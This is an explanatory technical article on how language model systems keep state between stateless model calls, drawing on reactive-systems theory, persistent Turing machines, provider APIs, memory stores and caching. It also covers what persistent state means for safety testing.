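# Persistent state between calls: what separates a stateless AI tool from a reactive system

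## Calls, state and reactive systems

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a request and receive an answer. A component is stateless if its output depends only on its current input, and stateful if earlier inputs can also affect what it does. The model behind a chatbot is stateless, but the chatbot as a whole usually is not, because the software around the model stores what happened earlier and supplies it again. People working on AI safety disagree about how reassuring the model's statelessness is, given the memory of the system around it.

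### What a call keeps

A *call* is one run of a model, which takes in text, returns a reply and stops. Apart from random sampling in the choice of words, the reply to a stateless call depends only on the input and on the model's *weights*, the many gigabytes of numbers that training produces. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) describes training in two phases. Developers first run months of computation on terabytes of text to extract patterns in how words relate to one another, then tune the result so that it answers people usefully. After that, the weights stay fixed, sometimes for years. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that the tens of thousands of identical servers running the company's Claude models all load the same unchanging file.

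Nothing a user types changes that file. *State*, by contrast, is information that earlier calls leave behind and that can change the reply to a later one. Weights come from training and are the same for everyone who uses the model, while state comes from use and differs between users and from day to day. Willison notes that many providers' terms allow them to use conversations to improve their models, so something a person types today may influence the weights of a later model. That can happen only through a new training run, which produces a new file and leaves the original model unchanged.

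In *Memento and Large Language Models*, Boaz Barak compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who remembers his life up to an injury but can form no new memories after it, and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. The comparison works particularly well for records of earlier conversations, which have no effect on a model until software puts them into its input, just as the hero's notes have no effect until he reads them.

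OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The user opens with "knock knock", the model replies "Who's there?", and the user types "Orange". If the software sent only "Orange", the model could not tell that it was part of a joke. So the software sends all three messages in a single request, each labelled with its speaker, and the model can produce the expected "Orange who?" The new call has access only to this transcript and not to the previous call, although to the user it looks like memory.

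The token counts in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* show this repetition. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word.) A request that contains only a greeting uses 12 input tokens. A request that repeats the greeting, adds the reply and asks a new question uses 30. Anthropic also tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model then continues a conversation that never took place, and for plain text like this, the request looks the same as one from a real conversation.

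The transcript has to fit into the *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data. The reply also counts towards the limit, as do any reasoning tokens the model generates. Barak put the limit for an early ChatGPT at 2,048 tokens, while OpenAI's guide gives 128,000 for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A larger window allows a longer conversation, but once the conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or condense part of the transcript, and details from the beginning can be lost.

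A *session* is a series of calls that share one conversation history or task log. A new chat normally begins a new session with an empty history. Some products carry information between sessions with a memory feature. In an example from an Anthropic tutorial, Claude writes down a preference on Tuesday and the product inserts it into a new conversation on Thursday. A *store* is anything outside the model that survives a call and that a later call can read, such as a chat log, a file or a database. The *deployed system* is the model together with its stores, its tools and the code that calls it. Two deployed systems with identical weights can reply differently to the same message because their stores differ.

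### Transformational and reactive systems

The vocabulary for programs that keep interacting with their surroundings is much older than language models and grew out of work on a fighter aircraft. David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, began consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries around the end of 1982, when it was building the Lavi jet. Harel (2009) recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that the electronics team could supply the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target but struggled to tell him what happened when the pilot pressed a given button. One volume of the specification described one response, and another, hundreds of pages in, described a different response for when a missile had locked on a ground target. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the air force did not know the answer. The button's effect depended on the aircraft's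 mode, and so on what had happened before.

In *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, Harel and Pnueli (1985) gave the name "reactive" to a broad class of systems that they considered especially hard to describe, and contrasted them with transformational systems. A *transformational system* takes an input, produces an output and stops. The usual example is a compiler, which reads a programmer's code, translates it into instructions that a processor can run, and exits. A *reactive system* keeps interacting with its surroundings, and an engineer describes it by its behaviour over time. In *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, Ngo (2016) gives the operating system as the counterpart to the compiler. It responds to key presses, menu choices and requests from other programs for as long as the machine is on, without producing a final output.

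Amir Pnueli later sharpened the definition with Zohar Manna. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) say that the main role of a reactive system is to maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment, "rather than to produce some final result on termination". An engineer specifying such a system therefore has to state how inputs and outputs relate over time, not just list the outputs that follow from each set of inputs, as Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) explain in *STATEMATE*.

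These definitions depend on continuing interaction, not on memory. *Statechart Diagrams*, a set of lecture notes from San José State University, makes the same point in passing when it says that a system's reaction to an event "might include" a change of internal state. A system can have continuing interaction without memory, or memory without continuing interaction. A simple doorbell responds to its surroundings for years but stores nothing between presses. A payroll program that reads last month's balances from a file depends on earlier runs, but each run takes its input, prints the payslips and ends.

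The parts of a reactive system need not be reactive themselves. In the diagrams that Harel and colleagues developed for designing such systems, the lowest-level activities may simply transform input into output. Separate data stores hold information between activities, and control activities determine when each one starts and stops. Their worked example is an early warning system that takes readings from a sensor, compares them with preset limits and alerts an operator when a reading is too high. The comparison is a very simple function, and the system is reactive because of how the data stores and control activities are arranged around it. A deployed language model system fits the same scheme, with the call as the transformation, the chat log or database as the data store, and the calling code as the control activity.

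### Why persistent state is proposed as the boundary

If interaction is what defines a reactive system, it may seem odd to draw the line at memory. The reason becomes clearer when one writes the steps out. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014), a paper on proving such programs correct, describes a reactive system as a machine that works in steps, and in each step reads its inputs, writes its outputs and updates its state. Let x_t be the input at step t, y_t the output and s_t the state. Then, leaving random sampling aside:

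y_t = g(x_t, s_t)

s_{t+1} = h(x_t, s_t)

The function g produces the output, and the function h produces the state for the next step. The steps form one history only if the state changes. If the state is the same s_0 at every step, h is no longer needed, and the output y_t = g(x_t, s_0) depends only on the present input. Each input would then produce the same output even if the steps were run in reverse order or on different computers.

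Requiring persistent state is a narrower test than Harel and Pnueli's 1985 definition, since it groups the doorbell, which is reactive under their definition, with stateless tools. Anyone who adopts persistent state as the boundary is therefore making a proposal about which interactions matter, and cannot cite the 1985 definition in support. The proposal has a formal basis in persistent Turing machines, idealised computers that handle a stream of inputs and keep one work tape from each computation to the next.

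The chat from earlier fits these equations with one adjustment. The new message is x_t, the transcript is s_t, and the model computes g. The update h is a line or two of ordinary code that appends the message and the reply to a list. The model is therefore a stateless function inside a stateful loop, and the loop would count as reactive on either definition. Barak argues from the theory of computation that this arrangement loses no capability in principle. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consults only a small internal state and one location in memory at each step, yet it can carry out computations of any complexity. A model with a short context and a good supply of notes could do the same if errors stay under control. Barak regards controlling errors as the harder problem.

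Memory is also separate from initiative, and a designer can add or remove either one without the other. A chatbot can have years of saved notes and still act only when someone speaks to it. A timer that calls a model every hour with a fixed prompt and discards each reply has no memory, but it acts without anyone asking. A system with both can pursue a task over days with nobody at the keyboard, and people who discuss "agents" often mean this combination.

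### What "stateless" means on the web

Many developers first meet the word "stateless" in web engineering, where it has a specific meaning. Roy Fielding, the main author of HTTP version 1.1, set out that meaning in his doctoral dissertation. Fielding (2000), in *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, requires each client request to contain all the information the server needs to understand it. The server may not draw on context stored from earlier requests, so the client, typically a browser, must hold the session and send whatever part of it the server needs.

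Fielding had practical reasons for wanting servers to store nothing between requests. A monitoring program can work out the full nature of a request from that request alone. Recovery from a partial failure is easier, and the server can quickly free its resources for other users. He also acknowledged the drawbacks. Clients send the same data repeatedly, and the server loses some control over how the application behaves, because the behaviour now depends on client software that others have written.

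Verborgh (2012) observes that many web applications clearly need state, and distinguishes application state from resource state. Application state is roughly where a particular user has got to, such as the third page of a set of search results, and under REST the client keeps it. Resource state is the content that the server looks after, such as a catalogue or a document. Fielding's design lets the server keep that content and change it on request. For example, a client can send in a new version of a document, and later requests from anyone will retrieve it. Statelessness in REST is a rule about where session state is held, so a stateless web server can still use a database with ten years of orders in it.

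Language model APIs have inherited both the term "stateless" and the arrangement it describes. Anthropic describes its Messages API as stateless "by default", and OpenAI calls each text request "independent and stateless", so the customer's software sends the transcript with each request. The providers can now also store the transcript. OpenAI lets a developer send the identifier of the previous response in place of the conversation, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Google's Interactions API also stores conversations unless the developer opts out, and keeps them for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. The model still has no memory of its own, and OpenAI bills all the earlier messages in the chain as input to each new response. But using an identifier reduces the visibility that Fielding valued, because an outside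 monitor that intercepts the request finds only the identifier and one new message, and needs access to the provider's store to see the rest.

### The safety question

Persistent state makes safety harder to establish by testing. In Manna and Pnueli's technical sense, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens. To prove one, an engineer shows that it holds at the start and that every step the program can take preserves it. The engineer can examine each input in a single state if the state never changes, but otherwise has to consider every state that earlier calls could have produced. If the system writes its own notes in ordinary language, no one can list all of those states.

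Opinions differ on whether to rely on statelessness for safety. Some would enforce it on the whole system by wiping memory after every task, so that each task starts from the same known state and nothing harmful can build up. Critics of relying on statelessness reply that a stateless call proves little, because the stores, tools and code around the model can carry almost anything forward, and that the deployed system should therefore be assessed. Others would keep the memory because it is useful, but control what the system may write down, who can read or correct it, and how long it lasts.

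## What a machine gains when its memory survives between runs

The choice between wiping memory, keeping it and governing it would hardly matter if memory made no difference to what a system can do. As before, x_t is the input at step t, y_t the reply and s_t the state. A stateless system computes y_t = f(x_t), while a stateful one follows two rules:

y_t = g(x_t, s_t)

s_{t+1} = u(x_t, s_t, y_t)

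The update rule u takes the reply y_t as an input, unlike the simpler rule h in the previous section. In a deterministic system this adds no information, because x_t and s_t already determine the reply. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the input and state alone don't determine the reply, and a chat log has to store it.

Random sampling also complicates the definition of "stateless". A stateless model can answer the same question in two different ways, so a changed answer does not prove that the system has a memory. The probability of each answer is what must stay the same. A system is stateless if, given the present input, its reply is independent of all earlier inputs and replies:

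P(y_t | x_t, x_1, y_1, …, x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) = p(y_t | x_t)

The definition covers earlier replies as well as earlier inputs. Suppose a system flips a coin on its first call, stores the result and repeats it in every later reply. Earlier inputs have no effect on it, and each answer taken alone is heads half the time, but anyone who has seen the first answer can predict all the others. The function p must also be the same at every step. Suppose a system ignores its input, answers 1 to its first three calls and answers 0 from then on. If p could change between steps, this system would count as stateless even though it is counting its calls, because its fourth answer is 0 whatever the earlier calls contained.

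### A one-bit memory

The smallest memory is a single bit, which is either 0 or 1. A machine with this memory might accept only one request, "next", and start with its bit at 0. When the bit is 0, the machine replies "odd" and changes the bit to 1. When the bit is 1, it replies "even" and changes the bit back to 0.

| Call | Request | Bit before | Reply | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | next | 0 | odd | 1 |
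| 2 | next | 1 | even | 0 |
| 3 | next | 0 | odd | 1 |
| 4 | next | 1 | even | 0 |

No function f can reproduce the reply column, because f(next) always has the same value. A stateless system that picks "odd" or "even" at random could match the column by luck, but the chance halves with every call and is 1 in 1,024 after ten calls.

*The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, Erkens's bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, describes a slightly richer machine of this kind. The machine counts the letter "a" across all the input received so far, and replies 0 if the total is odd and 1 if it is even. If a user sends "aaa" four times, the replies are 0, 1, 0, 1. The machine copies every input onto its tape and recounts the whole tape each time, although a single bit would be enough. Both designs would give the same replies, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to how much a system has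 stored about its past.

### Persistent Turing machines

An ordinary Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a control unit with a fixed set of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves along the tape. It starts with an input, and if it halts, what is left on the tape is the output. The model does not include a second run that could use anything from the first.

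Computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner (1998), in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, introduced the *persistent Turing machine*, which has a work tape that survives from one run to the next. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, called it a minimal extension of the ordinary Turing machine and suggested that it could model single-user databases and intelligent agents. Goldin and Wegner then worked out the theory with Scott Smolka in a paper for a workshop whose papers were collected in Aceto and Panangaden (2001), *Preliminary Proceedings of the 8th International Workshop on Expressiveness in Concurrency*.

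The machine has three tapes, and each run goes as follows:

1. The environment, meaning whoever or whatever uses the machine, puts a string on the input tape. The machine can read this tape but cannot change it.
2. The machine computes by the usual rules. Its work tape still holds whatever the previous run left there, or is blank if this is the first run.
3. The machine writes its answer on the output tape, which is blank at the start of every run, and halts.
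4. The environment takes the answer and supplies the next input. Nobody touches the work tape.

Each run of this kind counts as one *macrostep*, however many small steps it contains. In the notation above, the input tape holds x_t, the output tape holds y_t, and the work tape holds s_t before the run and s_{t+1} after it. If a run never ends, the machine enters a special state that it can never leave, and a marker replaces every later answer.

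Goldin, Smolka and Wegner describe the machine's behaviour as a stream, an endless sequence of input-output pairs. Their example is a latch that outputs 1 for the first input and, for each later input, the first bit of the one before it. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, the stream begins (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). The set of all streams a machine can produce is its *persistent stream language*, and two machines count as equivalent if their languages are the same.

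Erkens takes the example of an answering machine, which is closer to a product with a memory feature, from a later paper on the model. The command "record" adds the message that follows it to the work tape and returns "ok". "Play" returns everything on the tape, and "erase" clears the tape, restoring the machine to its original state, and returns "done". The same "play" command can therefore return a different answer each time.

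Engineers often describe interactive programs as transition systems, which are maps of states joined by arrows. In the *interactive transition system* that Goldin, Smolka and Wegner use, each arrow carries an input and the system's output in response, and a program must be able to list the arrows that do not lead to an endless run. A persistent Turing machine can be translated into such a map by treating each possible content of the work tape as a state and drawing an arrow for each macrostep. The latch needs only three states: blank, 0 and 1. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner prove that the translation also works in reverse, so every interactive transition system corresponds to a persistent Turing machine with matching states and arrows. Earlier work had shown that various transition systems could imitate Turing machines. The new theorem identified what a Turing machine needs to match transition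 systems, which is one tape that keeps its contents between macrosteps.

Erkens objects that a macrostep in the model hides all the work inside a run. As a result, a single state can have infinitely many arrows leaving it, and no program can always tell which runs will never end. He prefers the reactive Turing machine, which can send or receive a symbol at each small step. His objection concerns how finely the model describes interaction and does not affect the value of a tape that survives between runs.

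### Machines with a wiped tape

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner define an *amnesic* machine to measure what the surviving tape contributes. Like a persistent machine, it receives inputs and returns outputs forever, but it begins every run with a blank work tape. A machine that repeatedly takes a number and returns its square is amnesic, because each output depends only on the current input.

Since each run of an amnesic machine starts from the same blank tape, any input-output pair that can occur at step 50 can also occur at step 1. The machine's possible streams are therefore all the sequences of pairs that can occur on the first run. The proof that amnesic machines are strictly less expressive than persistent ones uses this fact.

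Half of the proof shows that persistent machines can produce every stream language that amnesic machines can. A persistent machine can erase its work tape at the start of every run, and it then behaves exactly like an amnesic one.

The other half uses the latch. With the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, its third pair is (0, 0). If an amnesic machine had the same set of streams as the latch, it could produce (0, 0) at step 3 and so could also produce it at step 1. But the latch always outputs 1 at step 1, so no amnesic machine can match it. The same argument applies to the one-bit machine above, which never outputs "even" first.

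### What "more expressive" means

Goldin and Wegner, following the computer scientist Robin Milner, define expressiveness by what an observer can see of a system's behaviour. One class of machines is more expressive than another if it can produce every pattern of behaviour the other can, and at least one more. The extra pattern may be as simple as "odd, even, odd, even". The theorem that persistent machines are more expressive therefore does not claim that they can solve problems ordinary computers cannot.

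Some of the model's inventors went further. In *The Origins of the Turing Thesis Myth*, Goldin and Wegner (2004) call it a myth that Turing machines model all computers. In *Computational Completeness*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin reject the idea that Turing machines are a complete and final model of computation, and compare it to the search for a "theory of everything".

Critics object that interaction gives a machine no power beyond Turing computability. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, calls the argument from interactive programs a "simple misunderstanding". Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson also contest the claims for interaction machines in *Are There New Models of Computation*, a reply to Wegner and Eberbach. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the thesis originally concerned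 computation by human beings, so an operating system that never finishes is not a counterexample to what Church and Turing claimed in 1936.

The critics are right about computability. Each macrostep is an ordinary Turing machine run on two strings, the input and the contents of the work tape, so an ordinary machine given both could compute the same answer. The theorem about amnesic machines still holds, because it compares what happens with and without the second string. The journal version of *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) also proposes something more modest than the talk of myths suggests. Its hypothesis is that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation, as a counterpart to the Church-Turing thesis about algorithms.

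Goldin, Smolka and Wegner argue that interaction cannot be removed by giving an ordinary machine the entire input stream in advance, because the environment produces inputs as it goes along. A user often decides on a second question only after reading the first answer, so the complete stream does not exist when the machine starts. But at any point the inputs so far do exist, and they are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

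### Unrolling the history

Any deterministic stateful system is equivalent to a function of its whole input history. The initial state s_1 is the same every time the system starts, so the first reply, y_1 = g(x_1, s_1), depends only on the input x_1. The update rule then computes s_2 from x_1, s_1 and y_1, so s_2 also depends only on x_1.

Now suppose that the state at some step t depends only on the inputs before it, x_1 to x_{t−1}. The reply y_t = g(x_t, s_t) then depends only on x_1 to x_t, and so does the next state, s_{t+1} = u(x_t, s_t, y_t). By induction the same holds at every step, and there is a function F such that

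y_t = F(x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

F keeps nothing between calls, so it always returns the same reply to the same list, whatever order the calls arrive in. A caller who keeps the list, appends each new input and sends the whole list every time will therefore see exactly the behaviour of the original stateful system. For the one-bit machine, F returns "odd" if the list has an odd number of entries and "even" otherwise.

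When replies are sampled, the caller also has to send the earlier replies, and F gives probabilities for the next reply instead of a single answer. Chat software sends the earlier replies when it resends a transcript of both sides of the conversation. If other people or programs can change the state, the history has to include their changes too. For example, one customer's messages alone will not reproduce the behaviour of a system whose database a colleague edited overnight. Before accepting that a product is stateless, one therefore has to know what counts as its input and who assembles it.

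Over 100 turns, a caller that resends the whole history each time sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, while a system with its own memory would receive 100. Resending also stops being exact if the caller drops old entries. If the caller of the one-bit machine keeps only the latest ten requests, the list always has ten entries from the tenth call onwards, and the reply is "even" every time. A caller that stored the single bit would still get correct replies. A short summary can preserve everything that matters to later replies if its designer knows in advance what will matter.

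### A language model as the processor

The proof sets no limit on the length of the list, whereas a real model has a limited context window. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, examines how that limit restricts a model and whether outside memory can make up for it. Schuurmans first notes that a deterministic model that takes in at most, say, 4,096 tokens is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Some computations need more memory as their input grows, and a finite automaton cannot carry them out for inputs of every length.

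He then gave Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory and left its weights unchanged. The memory is a dictionary that stores values under names. A short program fetches the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to, sends the prompt to the model, searches the reply for instructions such as "set this value to 1", and updates the dictionary. It repeats this cycle until the next instruction is "halt". The model acts as the computer's processor and the dictionary as its main memory.

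Schuurmans used the system to simulate U_{15,2}, a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a suitable description of that machine. Each state became a short prompt. In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it leaves the 0 in place, moves one cell to the right and goes to state B. If it reads a 1, it leaves the 1, moves right and stays in state A. The model's only task was to pick the correct instruction for the symbol it was given.

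Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 through the model and got the correct output each time. Since every step of the simulation is one of these cases, the check proves that the combined system follows U_{15,2} exactly, however long it runs.

The result requires unlimited external memory, which no real machine has. Schuurmans set the sampling temperature to zero so that the model always chose its most probable next token. He also restricted the program around the model to simple operations such as pattern matching, to keep that program from doing the interesting part of the computation. The prompts were fragile. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he rewrote them all without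 the "otherwise". The proof also doesn't address speed, and calling a model with 540 billion parameters to move one cell along a tape is very slow.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, concede that external pattern matching weakened the earlier result because it did some of the computation. They therefore removed the dictionary and the parsers and used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 with a single system prompt. At each step, the model reads a few symbols near the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, and the reading position then moves forward by one. A set of 2,027 rules for choosing the output is enough to simulate U_{15,2}, and the team checked that the model applied each one correctly.

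The 2024 paper describes this model as "unaided", which is fair with regard to the parsers. But the string can grow far beyond the context window, so something outside the model has to hold it and present the right part at each step. By the definitions used here, that string is a store. The paper shows how simple the store can be, but the model still needs one.

### What state costs a tester

Suppose a deterministic, stateless system accepts 100 possible inputs. A tester can cover everything it can do by trying each input once. If the system gains 10 bits of state, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible values, there are 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 pairs of input and state. Testing them all at a thousand per second still takes less than two minutes.

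The tester can use this count only if they can put the system into any chosen state and see which state it moves to next. Someone testing a product from outside usually has to reach its states by sending inputs. There are 100^5, or 10^10, sequences of five inputs, and trying them all at a thousand sequences per second would take about 116 days. The test would still miss any state that takes six or more inputs to reach.

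Ten bits is also a tiny memory. A kilobyte of notes, roughly a long paragraph, has 2^8192 possible values, a number with 2,467 digits. No real system would write most of them, and many of the rest would make no difference to later replies. These figures are therefore upper limits on the testing required, and a tester who knows how the memory is organised can often manage with far fewer tests. A step-by-step proof of the kind Manna and Pnueli describe would avoid the enumeration, but it needs a description of g that is simple enough to reason about, which billions of weights do not provide.

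Unrolling a stateful system into a function of its whole input history does not reduce the number of cases to test, because each sequence of inputs becomes one long input. A chat model may be a stateless function of its transcript, but 100 possible user messages make more than ten billion possible transcripts of up to five user messages, even if the model's replies are deterministic. A test that sends each message once in a new chat covers only the first turn. No one can try every possible message to a language model, with or without state, but statelessness still helps testers because the results do not depend on what came before. If a stateless system fails on 2 per cent of a random sample of requests, it should fail at about the same rate on similar requests next month. A stateful system's failure rate may change as its memory fills up, and testers can find out by how much only by measuring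 it.

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner prove a precise version of this difference. If two amnesic machines have the same possible input-output pairs on a single step, they will have the same possible streams forever. Persistent machines can match for any fixed number of steps and still differ later. Suppose one machine answers 1 for a thousand calls and 0 from then on, while another answers 1 for one more call before switching. A test of a thousand calls cannot distinguish them, and a similar pair exists for every other test length.

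When machines' rules leave some moves open, even testing at every finite length may not be enough to tell two of them apart. For example, one machine picks a number of any size at the start, outputs 1 that many times and then outputs 0 forever. A second machine can do the same, but can also output 1 forever. Every finite record from either machine could have come from the other, so no test that ends can distinguish them.

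Schuurmans's simulation shows that a complete test of the stateless part may reveal little about the whole system. His 29 checks cover everything the model has to do in the simulation, and the model passed them all. But whether the system will ever stop from a given starting tape is an instance of the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve that problem in every case.

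## Where language model systems keep state between calls

A persistent Turing machine keeps everything it carries forward on one work tape. A commercial language model system usually has several stores, controlled by different people, and their contents may last for five minutes or years. Anyone assessing such a system needs to know who writes to each store, who can read it, how long it lasts, how its contents get back into the model's input, and whether a user can delete them.

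Researchers use the word "memory" for more than state. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the knowledge in a model's weights as "implicit memory", although fixed weights hold no state in the sense used here. It distinguishes implicit memory from "explicit memory" in outside collections that the system searches and "agentic memory" that an agent keeps across interactions. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only mechanisms inside the model. It excludes memory that relies on prompts or outside software, which includes most of the mechanisms in current products.

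### Conversation histories

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's software keeps the transcript and sends all of it with every request. The developer decides where to store the transcript and for how long. Users can delete it only if the developer has built a way to do so.

Developers cannot always read everything they send back to the model. Many recent models generate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI returns this reasoning in encrypted form by default. Developers who manage the history themselves have to send the encrypted items back with the next request, and some models can then draw on the reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic requires developers to return a model's "thinking" blocks unchanged while the model is using tools, but the text field in these blocks is empty unless the developer has asked for a summary. A log of the visible messages can therefore leave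 out some of what the next call receives.

Providers can also keep the history themselves and let the developer refer to it by an identifier. In an example in Google's *Interactions API*, the developer sends the question "What is my name?" with the identifier of an earlier interaction.

In Google's *Interactions API*, the identifier restores the earlier inputs and outputs, but the developer has to send the tools, the settings and the system instruction (the developer's text telling the model how to behave) again with each request. If a developer writes "never delete a file without asking" in the system instruction and leaves it out of the next request, the model will receive the earlier conversation without that rule.

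Retention periods vary widely. OpenAI's Conversations API gives each conversation a lasting identifier that software can use across sessions, devices and jobs. OpenAI's usual 30-day limit does not apply to these conversations or to any response attached to one. Anthropic's message threads expire five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. In an older guide, *Messages examples*, Anthropic told developers that they "always" send the full history.

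Google lets developers delete a stored interaction at any time, but only if they know its identifier. A paying developer who has lost the identifier may have to wait up to 55 days for the data to expire. Developers can switch storage off, but then they can't use an identifier to continue the conversation. Unlike a Turing machine's tape, a conversation stored with OpenAI can branch into two with the same past, because a developer can use an identifier to continue from the same saved response twice.

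### Summaries in place of old turns

When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the software can replace the older part with a summary. OpenAI calls this compaction. After compacting a conversation, a developer following OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* starts the next request with the shortened version and adds the newest messages after it.

A line of code can keep an ordinary transcript by appending each message, which loses nothing. When the system keeps a summary instead, a model usually decides what to include, so the model helps compute the update rule u as well as the reply. Later calls cannot recover a detail the summary omits unless another store still has it, and every later call receives any mistake in the summary as part of the record.

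In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the programmer crowecawcaw found that summaries often lost the original prompt, the user's constraints and the contents of the files being edited. The agent then had to read the files again, and often needed the user to repeat the prompt. This is one person's experience, without measurements. Keeping the full transcript also causes a problem, according to crowecawcaw. If somebody edits a file after the agent has read it, the old contents, which a good summary would drop, stay in the history, where they take up space and can confuse the model.

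### Scratchpads, saved facts and files

An agent working through a long task often needs notes on its progress. Jia and colleagues describe a scratchpad for such notes as working memory. The calling code may also keep a task log of each tool call and its result. Google's stored interactions also serve this purpose because they include the model's thoughts, tool calls and tool results in order.

Suppose an agent has to update 40 files and its program crashes after the seventeenth. If its progress log survives, a new call can read it and start with file 18. Such logs usually matter for only one task, but they remain until a person or program deletes them, and an agent doing another task in the same folder may read them.

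Memory features carry material between sessions in two main ways. A product can save short facts, such as "prefers answers in French", and insert them into later conversations. It can also keep old chats and search them when a new message arrives. The search often represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software picks the passages closest to the new message and adds them to the model's input.

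Users can check saved facts more easily than search results because they can read the list and remove anything wrong. A search makes a new selection for every message, so a remark from last year may enter the input for one question and not for the next. If a product uses both methods, removing "prefers answers in French" from the list may not delete the chat in which the user said it, and a later search could find it there.

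Other agents keep their memory in ordinary files. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, uses plain text files that the agent reads and edits. Users can change or delete any line in a text editor, which gives them more direct control than the other methods do. However, any other program with write access to the folder can also change the files, and so can anyone who persuades the agent to write something down.

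### Weights that change during use

Some research designs store new information in the model's weights during use. Zhoubian and colleagues give Titans and TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training) as examples. As these models process text, they adjust some of their weights to reduce a measure of error, much as a developer's training program would. Titans also uses a measure of how surprising the text is to control what it stores.

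These weight changes are state between calls only if they outlast the call. A system that restores the original weights after each reply carries nothing forward. If the system keeps the changes, the call itself is no longer stateless, because the reply depends on weights that earlier calls altered. People can't read altered weights the way they read a note, and removing a single fact from them is difficult. Restoring a saved copy is more reliable, but it discards everything the model has learned since the copy was made. Zhoubian and colleagues list drift and instability among the main risks of updating a model this way.

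The table compares the seven mechanisms. "Developer" means whoever builds the product, and "user" means the person who uses it.

| Mechanism | Who writes it | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How it re-enters the input | Can a user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History resent by the client | The developer's software | The developer, except for encrypted items; the provider during each request | As long as the developer keeps it | The software sends all of it with each request | Only if the developer allows it |
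| History on the provider's server | The provider | The developer and the provider | Anthropic: 5 minutes after the last request. Google: 1 or 55 days. OpenAI: 30 days, or longer for conversation objects | The server looks it up by its identifier | Usually only through the developer, who needs the identifier at Google |
| Summary of old turns | Usually a model | The developer, if the provider returns it as readable text | Until the next summary or the end of the conversation | It takes the place of the old turns | Usually only with the whole conversation |
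| Scratchpad or task log | The model or the calling code | The developer and the agent | Usually one task, but longer if nobody clears it | The agent opens it, or the software inserts it | Depends on where the developer keeps it |
| Saved facts and past chats | The model, the user or the product's software | The provider of the product; the user, if the product displays them | Until someone deletes them or the product's time limit expires | The product inserts chosen facts or search results | Often, but a fact and the chat it came from may need separate deletion |
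| Plain files | The agent, the user, or any program with access | Anyone with access to the folder | Until someone deletes them | The agent opens them, or the software inserts them | Yes, with a text editor |
| Updated weights | The model's update rule | Nobody, as text | Until someone restores an earlier copy | They change the computation, not the input | Only by asking whoever runs the model to restore a copy |

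### Caches that save computation

A cache keeps the results of earlier work so that a computer need not repeat it. The cache remains after the call that filled it, so it is a store, but whether it holds state depends on what it contains.

A *prompt cache* stores intermediate results from processing a prompt. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to refer back to that token later. If another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, called the prefix, the provider can load the saved numbers for them. The model then processes the rest of the prompt and generates a new reply.

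OpenAI turns prompt caching on by default for supported models. On its recent models, a prompt prefix must be at least 1,024 tokens long to be cached. Writing the prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it usually costs a tenth of that ordinary price. At those rates, a developer who sends the same long instructions ten times would pay 2.15 times the ordinary price of sending them once (1.25 + 9 × 0.1), instead of 10 times.

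The developer still sends the whole prompt, or an identifier that lets the server find it, so the cache gives the model no extra text. OpenAI tells developers that caching does not change how the model generates its output. If computers did exact arithmetic, each possible reply would have the same probability with or without the cache, so the cache would store data without holding state.

Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The 16-bit format FP16, which is common in language models, keeps only slightly more than three digits. Using saved keys and values can change the order of the additions. The difference is usually too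 small to matter, but it can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

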